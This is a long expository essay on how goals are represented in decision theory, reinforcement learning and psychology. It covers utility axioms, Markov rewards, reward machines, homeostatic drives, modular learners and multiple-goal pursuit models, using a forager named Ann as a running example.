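Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns the more basic question of whether numbers can represent somebody's preferences at all. It deals with lotteries, which are gambles whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. A ≽ B means that Ann finds A at least as good as B, and A ~ B means that she finds them equally good. The mixture pA + (1 − p)B gives her A with probability p and B otherwise. The theorem requires her preferences to satisfy four axioms.

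Completeness requires that, for any two prospects A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Ann may prefer one or find them equally good, but she must be able to compare them. Completeness may fail for somebody who has to choose between a job abroad and staying near an ageing parent, and can't rank the two however long she thinks about it.

Transitivity means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. If each cup in a long row of coffees has one more grain of sugar than the one before, a person who can't taste the difference a single grain makes will find each cup as good as its neighbour, but may much prefer the first cup to the last.

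The independence axiom requires that, for any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Bowling and colleagues give the example of somebody who prefers an apple to a banana, and so must also prefer "apple on heads, chocolate on tails" to "banana on heads, chocolate on tails". A parent with one sweet and two children may not mind which child gets it and still prefer tossing a coin to choosing one herself. Her preference violates the axiom, which makes a mixture of two equally good outcomes exactly as good as either of them.

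The economist Maurice Allais described a more famous failure in 1953. Many people prefer a sure million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. The two choices differ only in the prize that both options give in the other 89 per cent of cases, which is one million in the first choice and nothing in the second.

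The last axiom, continuity, requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Suppose Ann prefers two baskets of berries to one, and one basket to death. Then at some probability of death, she is indifferent between one basket for certain and a gamble between two baskets and death. People accept similar gambles when they cross busy roads to buy slightly better bread, though many would say they'd never do so.

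Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function satisfies all four axioms. A modeller who has Ann maximise the expected sum of G_Ann therefore assumes that her preferences satisfy all four.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study agents whose preferences violate the continuity axiom. Melvin Hausner had proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three axioms can still be represented with numbers, though each outcome may need several. These lists of numbers are compared like words in a dictionary, so a later number counts only if the earlier ones are equal. Shakerinava and colleagues add a condition they call Safety First, under which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a prospect worse than every safe one. Representing these preferences takes two utilities, the first for safety and the second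 for everything else.

Taken literally, Safety First would make Ann give up any number of berries to avoid the slightest extra danger, so berries would matter only when two plans were exactly equally safe. A large but finite penalty for death is usually closer to how people behave. If death scores −1,000,000 and each berry scores 1, Ann accepts a one-in-a-million risk of death for anything worth more than about one berry.

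Psychologists have found that people violate these axioms in many ways. Bowling and colleagues answer that what a person wants is distinct from how she pursues it, and that their results assume goals that someone could express rationally. This answer works for a person who made Allais's choices, sees the inconsistency and wants to correct it, but less well for the parent, who would still toss the coin after thinking it over. A modeller can accommodate her by treating "gets the sweet after a fair toss" and "gets the sweet because Mum chose" as different outcomes. Her preferences then satisfy independence, but the outcome now includes how it came about, much as an enlarged state includes the past.

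### A fifth condition and the reward hypothesis

When Ann's preferences over whole histories satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility. One can then define the reward for each step as the utility it adds. Bowling and colleagues regard this as a trivial way to satisfy the reward hypothesis, because the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it. To get a Markov reward, they add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t·A be the history that begins with step t and continues as A. For each t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

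1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

This is easier to read in terms of utilities:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting the same step before two futures multiplies their difference in value by γ(t), which can shrink the difference but not reverse it. If γ(t) is 1 and Ann faces an even chance of a good or a bad future, she doesn't mind which of the two is delayed.

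Bowling and colleagues' theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ(t) for which

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

for every history h. The discount may differ from step to step, so the usual model with a single γ is a special case.

Ann's taste for variety breaks the fifth axiom. She prefers a future with nuts after eating berries and a future with berries after eating nuts, so the axiom implies that each future is better than the other when considered alone. As a claim about a mind, the axiom means that Ann's past affects which of two futures she prefers only if her present situation still contains a record of it. Gratitude, revenge, boredom and promises are all exceptions.

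*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) had already examined a weaker condition, memorylessness. It requires only that the past never change which of two futures Ann prefers, and it leads to a reward r(t) and a multiplier m(t) for each step. The multiplier can be any positive number and scales the utility of everything that follows. An illness that halves the enjoyment of all later meals has a multiplier of 0.5. If a parent cares twice as much how things turn out after a child is born, the birth has a multiplier of 2. The fifth axiom excludes this multiplier because γ(t) can't exceed 1.

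Stronger conditions lead to simpler goals:

| Condition | What it assumes about Ann | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | The past never changes which future she prefers | r(t) + m(t) u(rest), with m(t) above 0 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | The past also never makes the difference between two futures larger | r(t) + γ(t) u(rest), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
| Additivity | The past doesn't affect the size of the difference at all | r(t) + u(rest) |
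| Path-obliviousness | Only where she starts and ends matters | φ(end) − φ(start) |

The function φ, called a potential, gives each state a value, and the path between two states adds nothing. Path-obliviousness suits chess, where only the result counts, but not gymnastics, where judges score the whole performance. Under additivity, Ann can plan each part of her day without considering the parts already settled. None of these conditions allows for Ann's taste for varied meals unless the state records her last meal.

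Whether the reward hypothesis is true depends partly on whether the modeller may change what the state includes. In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate prove that scalar Markov rewards can't express certain tasks that involve several objectives, aversion to risk, or what is possible as well as what happens. Bowling and colleagues accept that there are such tasks and look for the axiom or assumption that each one violates. The disagreement is small for Ann's meals, because the modeller can keep the hypothesis by adding yesterday's meal to the state and has to drop it only if the state is fixed.

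### Things that do not compare

Adding memory doesn't help if Ann has no ranking to begin with. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang. A stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length. The same may be true of happiness and justice. Because of the completeness axiom, anyone who puts a person's goals into a scalar reward function assumes the person can compare any two things.

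The usual reply is that an agent must still choose. If Ann has one hour before dark, she will either pick berries or sit with her sister, and a simulation has to produce one or the other. The modeller can then treat whichever she does as the one she prefers.

A number attached to each state can account for any single choice, but a goal function has to fit many choices at once. If picking berries and sitting with her sister scored exactly the same for Ann, one extra berry would decide between them. If she can't compare them, one extra berry makes no difference, and ten may not either. A single number can't represent this, because any addition to one side breaks a tie.

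An alternative is to keep several scores separate. Miura (2023) proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that rewards with several dimensions can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. The modeller can express even Ann's taste for variety without any memory, by counting berry meals and nut meals separately and accepting any plan with at least one of each.

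Bowling and colleagues point out that the extra flexibility means violating at least one axiom. Suppose the modeller applies Ann's minimum requirements to expected numbers of meals, as a common type of model does. Ann could then toss a coin on Monday and eat berries on both days if it lands heads and nuts on both days if it lands tails. The expected number of each meal is one, so the plan meets her requirements, although she finds both results unacceptable.

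### How goals combine

Abel and Ho are concerned with how people put goals together more than with which goals a number can represent. Someone who wants to run the Boston Marathon and avoid injury can form the goal of running it uninjured, and will increase her training more gradually. People also combine goals with knowledge, so if she learns that stretching prevents injuries, she will start to stretch.

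The best behaviour for a combined goal may not be a blend of the best behaviours for its parts. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat has one best route for collecting a large cheese and a small blue one, and another for collecting the large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes could take the rat straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals first and then plan a route.

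A goal function can make the rat collect all three cheeses if the modeller adds their rewards and the rat plans for the total, provided the detours are worth the effort. But adding two goals is different from joining them with "and". A runner who maximises a sum will accept an injury if the race is worth enough to her, whereas the goal of finishing uninjured doesn't allow that trade. Abel and Ho refer to work by Tasse and colleagues that lets a designer join reward functions with "and", "or" and "not" under a few assumptions.

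They also borrow the linguists' distinction between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. Rewards are the form of a goal, and the preferences they represent are its meaning. Two goals can mean nearly the same thing and still differ in how useful they are. "Cook at home more" and "eat out less" call for much the same behaviour, but the first is easier to plan from because you can start with a single dish instead of all the restaurants to avoid.

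Changing the form of a goal can also change its meaning by accident. Suppose a runner rewards herself whenever she beats the previous day's time, to stay motivated. If she attaches no penalty to getting slower, her best plan is to keep slipping back and improving again. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that extra rewards can avoid such side effects if each is a difference in potentials, so that slipping back loses as much reward as improving gained. A modeller who rewards Ann for each berry gained must therefore also penalise her for each one lost, or she could earn more by moving the same berry in and out of her basket.

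### Goals as programs and logical conditions

Some notations keep the parts of a goal visible. In classical planning, a goal is a condition that a state either meets or fails to meet, such as "at home with a full basket". Linear temporal logic adds operators for next, always, eventually and until. It can express Ann's taste for variety directly as "always, if she eats berries today, she next eats something else", and likewise for nuts. Each formula is true or false of a whole history, and a policy's score is the probability that the formula is true of the history it produces.

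*Reward Machines* (2020) describes a device with a few internal states that change as events occur and determine which rewards the agent gets. Ann's machine would need one state for "last ate berries" and one for "last ate nuts", and would reward her for switching. The rewards are Markov if one counts the machine's state as part of the world's state, so a reward machine is a compact way of enlarging the state. Its memory is finite, so it can't count without limit. If Ann could borrow any number of berries, the machine couldn't check that she had returned exactly as many as she borrowed.

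Comparisons of these languages seem to conflict. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) ranks reward machines below temporal logic because they can't express conditions on infinite histories, such as returning to the patch again and again forever. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that each can express objectives that the other can't. They compared 17 ways of writing objectives by the policy rankings each can produce. A reward machine can score three results 3, 2 and 1, but a formula can only be true or false, which limits the rankings it can produce. Subramani and colleagues argue that none of the 17 is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

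A goal can also be a program that produces rewards, as Davidson and colleagues proposed in 2025. Suppose Ann and Ben invent a game of throwing pine cones into a basket. A hit scores one point, or two from behind the log, and the game ends after three misses. These rules take a few lines to write as a program, while a table would need a separate entry for every combination of position, score and misses. Ann and Ben can also make up a new game by changing one line of the program.

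### Goal-models

Even when a program assigns the scores, people must be able to say what counts as a point. In *On Goal-Models*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2026) doubts that people pursue their more ambitious goals by scoring states like this. He proposes that they have goal-models, which are like their models of the world but represent how the world should be. He calls goal-models "local but deep" and utility functions "global but shallow", because utility functions typically score every possible state by a few simple features, such as how much a person consumes.

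Ngo's main example is an architect building a great cathedral. She has an ideal in mind, including how the parts should fit together. She may be unable to say how far a given cathedral falls short of it, or to choose between gambles on two imperfect ones, but he thinks these are the wrong questions to ask her. She keeps doing whatever seems to bring the cathedral closer to the ideal. A guided rocket similarly corrects its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss on one side or the other.

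Steering like this works best near the goal. A chief executive can keep a company on course, but a high-school student who wants to become a chief executive must first choose between plans by how likely each is to succeed. That looks more like using a utility function. Ngo suggests that the standards for such choices come from another steering process, in which people act to maintain their idea of who they are.

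Ngo describes the idea as "fairly inchoate" and offers no formal definition or experiment. It is also unclear how the architect should choose between a lower spire and thinner walls when the money runs out, because her ideal includes a high spire and thick walls but no ranking of the two. If she can choose sensibly, she is making at least some of the comparisons that a utility function would supply.

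Readers raised further objections in the comments. One asked where people's identities come from and why they prefer some to others. Someone replied that new identities have to fit earlier ones, and that the process ultimately goes back to what the brain's chemistry rewarded, so the explanation still depends on reward. Another reader pictured goals as layers, from seeing one's family down to booking a flight, and objected that lower goals also influence higher ones, since trouble with the flight can make somebody reconsider the visit.

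Other readers offered support. One mentioned decision transformers, programs that predict what an agent would do if it were going to win and then act on the prediction. They work fairly well without a utility function, but they easily mistake coincidence for cause and don't reliably pick the action most likely to lead to the result. Another reader compared a goal-model to a program and a utility function to a table of the program's outputs. A person can sometimes work out part of the table from the program, at least approximately and for the situations in which she has to act. But when something she values turns out not to exist, the program may help her repair the goal, because it contains the reasons that connect the goal's parts.

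## Several needs in one agent

So far Ann has mostly wanted berries. A real forager also gets thirsty and tired, and she can't pick, drink and sleep at the same time. A modeller can build several wants into one agent by adding them up with weights, by scoring how far its body is from a healthy condition, or by giving each want its own learning program and letting the programs compete for control.

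### Weighted sums

In a weighted sum, the modeller scores each want separately, multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. Suppose an agent, Ann, scores 2 for each unit of food and 1 for each unit of water, and in an hour she can collect either three units of food or five of water. An hour of eating scores 6 and an hour of drinking scores 5, so she always eats. If the modeller doubles the weight on water, she always drinks. Some weights make the two hours score the same, but then she has no reason to alternate. If thirst can kill her and end the run, a patient Ann will drink just enough to stay alive and spend the rest of her time eating, but that balance comes from the simulation's rules rather than her goal function.

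Weighted sums work better when the separate scores aren't proportional to amounts. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes adding a penalty, weighted by λ, to an agent's task objective when internal variables such as energy or temperature leave their preferred ranges. Success at the task may then be unable to compensate for severe internal damage, but a weight alone can't guarantee this. If the penalty for overheating is 50 and λ is 2, any task worth more than 100 still justifies overheating. To prevent this, the modeller must cap the task's reward or let the penalty grow without limit as the agent nears failure.

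### Drive functions

In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull argued that animals act to reduce drives such as hunger, which arise when the body departs from the condition it needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a reward for a learning agent. ("Homeostatic" refers to keeping the body's condition stable.) If h_i is the current level of bodily variable i and h*_i is its desired level, or setpoint, the drive is

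D(H) = ( Σ_i |h*_i − h_i|^n )^(1/m)

and the reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

r = D(H_t) − D(H_{t+1})

The exponents n and m determine how quickly a growing gap becomes urgent and how the needs affect one another. With n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is simply the sum of the squared gaps. Suppose Ann's setpoints for food and water are both 10, and she has 4 units of food and 8 of water. Her drive is 6² + 2² = 40. Two units of food would reduce it to 4² + 2² = 20, which earns her 20, while two units of water would reduce it to 36, which earns her only 4. If she had 8 units of food and 4 of water, the rewards would swap:

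| Food, water | Drive | Reward for two units of food | Reward for two units of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| 8, 4 | 40 | 4 | 20 |
| 4, 4 | 72 | 20 | 20 |
| 10, 10 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

Ann's goal, D, stays the same all day, though someone who saw her go to the bushes in the morning and to the stream at noon might think it had changed. Only her body has changed. If the state is enlarged to include her body, one fixed function produces wants that come and go. It also gives her a reason to stop eating at the setpoint, because eating beyond it increases the drive.

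The squares also make her cautious. At food level 4, two units for certain earn 20. A coin toss between nothing and four units earns either 0 or 32, an average of 16, so she prefers the certain meal.

With these exponents, thirst has no effect on what food is worth to her, but if n > m > 1, thirst makes food worth less. With n = 4 and m = 2, two units of food give a hungry Ann a reward of 19.7 when her water is at 8 but only 11.5 when it is at 4. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hunger inhibited sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduced animals' appetite for phosphorus. In the same range of exponents, larger portions are more rewarding, food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, and animals avoid risk. Rats do work harder for bigger portions and when they are hungrier. But Keramati and Gutkin chose this range because it produces these patterns, so the patterns are only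 modest evidence that brains compute such a function.

Keramati and Gutkin also proved that an agent that maximises this reward keeps its body as stable as possible. The proof is short if we write the return out for a run that never ends, with a drive that stays within bounds:

Σ_t γ^t (D_t − D_{t+1}) = D_0 − (1 − γ)(D_1 + γD_2 + γ²D_3 + …)

When γ is below 1, Ann can increase her return only by reducing the discounted sum of her later drives, because she can't change her starting drive D_0. In a finite run with γ = 1, the return is the starting drive minus the final one, so Ann would do as well by starving until dusk and then eating as by eating at noon. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount the future to stay healthy, but this depends on their choice to reward changes in the drive. If the modeller penalised Ann for the level of her drive at every step, she would have a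 reason to eat early even without discounting.

An agent that maximises this return also prepares for needs it doesn't yet have. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The fall in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same warming response, because a small deviation early prevented a larger one later. An agent may also let one variable get worse for a while. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) gives the example of fever, which takes body temperature away from its setpoint but helps the body recover from infection.

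Other experiments are harder to reconcile with the theory. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that gave them water by mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight into the stomach, although both met the need. Keramati and Gutkin answer that animals estimate from taste and smell how much a meal or drink will reduce the drive, and are rewarded according to that estimate. This would also explain the appeal of saccharine, which tastes like food but supplies no energy. But relying on estimates weakens the link between reward and health, because the proof holds only if the estimates are right on average.

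Artificial learners can also fail to learn the policy that maximises a drive reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents had three growing needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. In some runs they also had an action that reset all three needs to zero. Relief could earn an agent at most 0.75 per attempt, and in every layout that Metoyer checked, some way of completing the task earned more. The best policies found used the reset once or twice and still reached the goal. Yet agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs with the reset, compared with 71 of 80 without it. With the reset available, their choices stayed close to random, so a modeller who knew only which policy maximised the reward would have predicted their behaviour badly. When each reset reduced the reward by 0.1, agents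 learned the task in every run.

### A separate learner for each need

A drive function combines the needs before the agent learns anything, but the modeller can instead keep them separate until the agent has to act. Each need then has its own module, a learning program that estimates how good each action is for that need, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Suppose Ann's food module scores walking to the bushes 8 and walking to the stream 2, while her water module scores them 1 and 5. The totals are 9 and 7, so she walks to the bushes.

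*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs in a grid world with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. Standing on a resource raised the matching bodily variable, and all four variables fell slowly with time. Each agent saw the nearby resources and its own four variables, which began at 0.5 and had setpoints of 5. It learned over a single life of 30,000 steps.

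One design used a single neural network, rewarded for reducing a drive that combined all four needs. The other used four smaller networks with about as many parameters in total. Each received all of the agent's input but was rewarded only for its own need. Dulberg and colleagues tuned settings such as the discount factor for the single network, then used them for both designs. They scored an agent by adding up the gaps between its four levels and their setpoints, then averaging this total over the second half of its life.

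The single network did better when it spent longer trying random actions at the beginning. The modular agent did as well as the best single networks, or better, with almost no random exploration. It also stabilised its needs sooner, while the single network first overshot the setpoints.

Dulberg and colleagues attribute the difference to conflict between modules. When Ann's food module outweighs the others and she goes to the bushes, her water module also learns what is there, a place where it would not have led her. When one module exploits its knowledge, the others explore, so the agent gathers varied experience without having to act at random.

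In another test, the researchers fixed one variable at 20 halfway through the run. The modular agent kept the other three stable, while the single network's control of them deteriorated and didn't clearly recover. This is weaker evidence for modules than it appears, because with n = 4 and m = 2, the fixed variable shrank the single network's rewards for the other needs but not the modules' rewards. With that variable 15 units from its setpoint, the single network received a reward of about 0.002 for closing a gap of 1 in another need, compared with 1 if every other need had been satisfied. Using the sum of squared gaps would have made the test fairer, since the single network's reward would then have equalled the sum of the modules' rewards.

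The group's later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), covers more environments. Modular agents coped better when the world changed and kept their needs stable as the number of needs grew. The paper attributes this to the exploration that modules produce and to a more efficient representation of the problem, since a network that handles one need has less to learn.

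More recent work has limited the claim somewhat. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), a single learner managed two resources in continuous space and time, so an agent with two needs can do without modules. Metoyer found that combining several needs in one learner's reward didn't help it explore, once the comparison accounted for the rewards that the needs gave for useful steps such as picking up a key. If conflicting needs do help exploration, they probably have to belong to separate learners, as Dulberg and colleagues' explanation implies.

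### One goal split up, or several goals?

The 2023 paper suggests that the advantages of modules may explain why people have long described themselves as having "multiple selves". Its experiments support a narrower conclusion, that modules were a better way to learn to serve one goal, which the designers had divided into four parts. The researchers judged both designs by the total gap between the agent's needs and their setpoints. On that measure, a single learner with unlimited experience and the right reward could do at least as well as any set of modules.

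A reader of *complex behavior from simple sub agents*, a post about a similar simulation, made the same point. Such a model shows that simple subagents can produce familiar human behaviour, but that isn't strong evidence that human minds contain them.

Splitting a goal among modules can also change it. In a standard design, each module estimates the value of an action as if it would make all the later choices itself. Suppose Ann stands in a clearing one step away from the bushes, the stream and a shelter, and reaching each place is worth 10 to a different module. With γ at 0.9, waiting is worth 9 to each module, because each estimate is calculated as if Ann will go to that module's place next. The total is 27. Walking to the bushes is worth 10 to the food module but only 8.1 to each of the others, whose places are then two steps away, for a total of 26.2. So Ann waits, and because nothing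 changes, she keeps waiting. A single learner would visit the three places in turn and get a return of about 24.7. A random step would get Ann moving, but avoiding the problem requires a better way of combining the modules. Dulberg and colleagues suggest using another learner to adjust how much each module counts.

Some ways of combining modules produce behaviour that fits no single goal function. *Selection processes for subagents* compares such agents to a financial market, where a trade takes place only if nobody loses by it. Suppose Ann has a food module and a rest module, and changes activity only if the change is worse for neither. If she is picking berries, she continues, because resting would be worse for the food module. If she is resting, she continues, because picking would be worse for the rest module. No single ranking of picking and resting explains both. Even so, nobody could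 lead her through a series of changes that left both needs worse off, because she would refuse the first change that harmed either one. Behaviour like this in people would be better evidence for several goals than anything in the grid world, although a modeller could still fit a single goal function by adding Ann's current activity to the state.

### How people divide their effort

Psychologists have studied the same problem by giving people two tasks and too little time. In a 2007 experiment by Aaron Schmidt and Richard DeShon, participants made timetables for students queuing at two fictitious colleges, while new students kept joining both queues. Participants usually worked on the longer queue, but switched to the shorter one as the deadline approached.

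Vancouver, Weinhardt and Schmidt (2010), in *A Formal, Computational Theory of Multiple-Goal Pursuit*, built a model that reproduces this switch. For each goal, the person measures the gap between the target and what she has done so far, then multiplies it by the goal's importance to get its valence, the value of working on it now. She also estimates how long closing the gap would take and compares this with the time left to get her expectancy, how likely she thinks she is to succeed. She multiplies valence by expectancy and works on the goal with the higher product, then repeats these steps as her work changes the gap and time passes.

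A later version of the model calculates expectancy as

E = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(time left − time needed)))

where s is the person's sensitivity to time. If she has exactly as much time as she needs, E is 0.5.

Suppose Ann still needs 30 berries and 10 nuts, each item takes a minute to collect, both goals matter equally and s is 0.1. With an hour left, her expectancy is 0.95 for the berries and 0.99 for the nuts. Multiplying these by the gaps gives 28.6 for berries and 9.9 for nuts, so she picks berries. With the same gaps but only ten minutes left, her expectancies would be 0.12 and 0.5, and the products 3.6 and 5, so she would collect nuts. A larger gap makes a goal more likely to be chosen when there is time to close it, but less likely when there isn't.

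An agent that scored a point for each target it met could make the same choices, because the order of the foods wouldn't matter with an hour left, and only the nuts would be within reach with ten minutes left. But in the model, Ann doesn't compare whole plans. How strongly a goal attracts her depends on how much work remains on it, and finishing it is worth nothing extra. With plenty of time, she would therefore leave a goal that needed one more berry to work on one that needed ten more nuts.

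The model also predicts that a closer deadline makes people less likely to work on a goal, because it lowers expectancy and leaves valence unchanged. Most research on motivation has found the opposite. Ballard, Vancouver and Neal (2018), in *On the pursuit of multiple goals with different deadlines*, tested the prediction in four experiments with students at an Australian university, 178 of whom completed them.

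The students ran a simulated farm with two crops. Each crop had to reach 180 cm by the end of its growing season, and the students could water only one crop a week. In the standard set-up, a crop grew an average of 6 cm in each week they watered it and not at all in other weeks. One crop's season always lasted 30 weeks, and the researchers varied the length of the other's. When the shorter season ended, a new crop replaced the old one, so that nobody would favour the earlier deadline in the hope of free time afterwards.

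| Experiment | Students | What varied besides the deadline | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | Distance to the target height | The earlier deadline usually came first, but not when the crop had very far to grow |
| 2 | 36 | Distance, with time pressure held constant | The earlier deadline still came first, and greater distance slightly increased priority |
| 3 | 42 | Time pressure | With short deadlines, moderate pressure attracted the most effort |
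| 4 | 52 | Distance and time pressure | The earlier deadline came first again, and the effect of distance was weak |

Time pressure here is the ratio of the time needed to the time available. Ballard and colleagues compared the original model with three variants. One replaced distance with time pressure in the valence, another discounted goals with later deadlines, and the third did both:

U = (importance × time pressure × E) / (1 + Γ × time left)

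The number Γ sets how strongly a person discounts. This combined variant gave the best explanation for 123 of the 178 students. Discounting alone was best for 25, time pressure alone for 15 and the original model for 15. Most of the 25 came from Experiment 2, where the researchers could hardly distinguish the discounting variant from the combined one.

Both additions seem necessary within this family of models, but none of the four models includes planning ahead, so the comparison doesn't show whether the students were worse than maximisers, or even different from them. In scheduling, it is a standard result that if one worker can finish every job on time, always working on the unfinished job with the earliest deadline will also finish them all on time. The crops' random growth complicates this, but a sensible planner would often have watered the earlier crop first without discounting anything.

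*A General Architecture for Modeling the Dynamics of Goal-Directed Motivation and Decision-Making* (Ballard, Neal and colleagues, 2022) combines six theories of this kind into one framework, the GOAL architecture. It models motivation as depending on the distance to the goal, the time left and the rate of progress needed to finish, and it covers both goals a person wants to reach and outcomes she wants to avoid. In three experiments and data from professional basketball, people relied more on distance and the required rate than on time itself. How much each factor mattered depended on whether they were pursuing a goal or avoiding an outcome. None of the earlier theories alone could account for all the results.

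### Goals that help or block one another

In these experiments, time spent on one goal left less for the other. Everyday goals are connected in more ways. Goal systems theory, which the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and colleagues set out in 2002, treats a person's goals and the means of reaching them as a network. Advancing a career might require developing a new business strategy, which requires looking through the sales figures. One means may also serve several goals at once, as when Ann forages with a friend and gets both berries and company.

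A 2019 thesis, *The Development and Validation of a Hierarchical Multiple-Goal Pursuit Model*, added this network to Vancouver and colleagues' model and tested the result on people who made timetables for imaginary students. Participants with two tasks preferred a means that advanced both. When they had only one task, they could find the same means less attractive, even though it still worked. Comparison with the simulation suggested that people weren't simply choosing the highest-utility option at each step.

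People asked to list their current goals typically give 10 to 15, according to a review by Gorges and Grund (2017), *Aiming at a Moving Target*. Pursuing one goal can make another easier or harder to reach. Some goals conflict only because time, money or energy is short. Others conflict by their nature. For example, a manager who wants to be friends with her staff and also has to evaluate their work would still face that conflict if she had more time.

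Goals can conflict at one level of the network but not at another. Being a good friend and doing well at work are compatible as general aims, but on Thursday evening there may be time for only one. Two means to the same goal can also conflict, as when someone who wants to stay in touch with friends has to choose between Jane's party and helping Tom move. A weighted sum with one weight for friendship and another for work would not represent this second conflict, because both options add to the friendship term.

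Goal conflict is harder to measure than to define. It is usually defined as one goal a person wants to accomplish interfering with another she wants to accomplish at the same time. One method is to ask her to list her goals and rate how much each pair interferes, which takes 66 ratings for 12 goals. But two goals she rates as conflicting may never trouble her if she never pursues both at once. She may also discover a conflict only when she starts to plan her week.

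Researchers can instead look for conflict in what people do and experience, but they must then decide what counts as conflict, as Gorges and Grund point out. Switching between two tasks might be a sign of conflict, but it might also be an efficient way to finish both. Brooding over which goal to choose could itself be a conflict, or it could only precede one. Studies define conflict differently, so their results are hard to compare.

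Some of the findings are still a problem for the fixed single-goal model as a claim about minds. People who have settled on one activity may enjoy it less and do it worse because they keep thinking about the alternative, even if they never switch. In the standard model, an option that Ann has rejected has no further effect on her. A modeller could add distraction to the state and let it slow her down, but the goal function itself does not explain why a rejected option would distract her.

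### Distances to many desired states

Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, extend drive functions from the body to human ambitions. They note that reinforcement learning does not explain where rewards come from in nature. A video game's program supplies a score, but an animal that eats an apple gets only the taste, and its brain has to work out what the taste is worth. Juechems and Summerfield propose that brains do this by comparing the current state with a desired one. People would have setpoints for money, health or moral worth, just as they have them for warmth and water, and a reward would be a reduction in the overall distance from these setpoints.

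They argue that this makes long-term choices more manageable. A school student who wanted to maximise her lifetime reward would have to compare an enormous number of possible futures. If she first decides to become a lawyer, she can work backwards from that goal to law school, then to her exams and finally to whether she should go out tonight. New York taxi drivers provide some evidence that even money can have a setpoint. They tended to stop work after earning a certain amount, even on busy days when another hour would have paid especially well.

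Juechems also tested whether people try to keep two quantities in balance. Participants stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and their earnings depended on the smaller of the two counts, so a zoo with two lions and six elephants earned 2. Participants' choices depended on how many animals were on offer and which kind they had fewer of. Activity in one area at the front of the brain tracked how far each choice restored the balance, and activity in another tracked how unbalanced the zoo was.

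The brain data suggest that people keep track of both quantities, but their choices don't show that they had two goals. Participants earned money for keeping the zoo balanced, so someone who cared only about money would also have tried to do it. Juechems and Summerfield accept that their conclusions may be limited because both animals were ultimately worth money.

Their formula also keeps much of the single-function view. The brain represents the needs separately but then combines their gaps into one distance, and the reward is the fall in that distance. This is Keramati and Gutkin's calculation with more kinds of needs. The exponents n and m determine how far the needs compete. Suppose Ann's gaps are 6 for food and 2 for water. If both exponents are 1, two units of food and two of water are worth the same to her. If both are 2, the food is worth nearly six times as much, and if both are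 10, the water is worth practically nothing. An agent that always seems to attend to its most urgent need may therefore still be maximising one number.

Juechems and Summerfield also concede that a defender of standard reinforcement learning could treat hunger as part of the environment, though they find this less convincing for moods and moral attitudes. They accept, too, that people do some things just because they like them. Someone who takes another bite of dessert when already full isn't moving towards any obvious setpoint.

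Juechems and Summerfield's largest concession is that they don't know how people come to have their setpoints. Those for food and water are probably innate, but nobody is born wanting to be a lawyer. They can't explain such a goal as chosen for the reward it will bring, as one could in standard reinforcement learning, because in their theory the reward depends on already having the goal. They suggest that some goals are means to earlier ones and that others come from friends or advertising.

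## Choosing, keeping and changing goals

Whether a fixed goal function can describe people whose goals change depends on the kind of change. A forager who stops eating because she is full and a student who decides to become a lawyer might both seem to have changed goals, but the forager will want the same food again tomorrow, while the student wants something she didn't want last year.

### Four kinds of change

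Ann may lose interest in berries because she has eaten enough, but her need for food will return. She may leave the bushes because she remembers that she also needs firewood. She still wants berries, but her attention has moved to another goal she already had. She may also gain a new goal, such as learning to weave after watching a neighbour make a basket. Finally, her standard for judging goals may change. If she has a child, she may start to judge all her plans, including the weaving, by what they do for the child.

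A modeller who enlarges the state can reproduce all four with a fixed function:

| What changes | What the modeller adds to the state | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| A need is met | How much food is in Ann's body | Why her body needs that amount |
| Attention moves | The goal she is pursuing now | Why she keeps to one goal for a while and then drops it |
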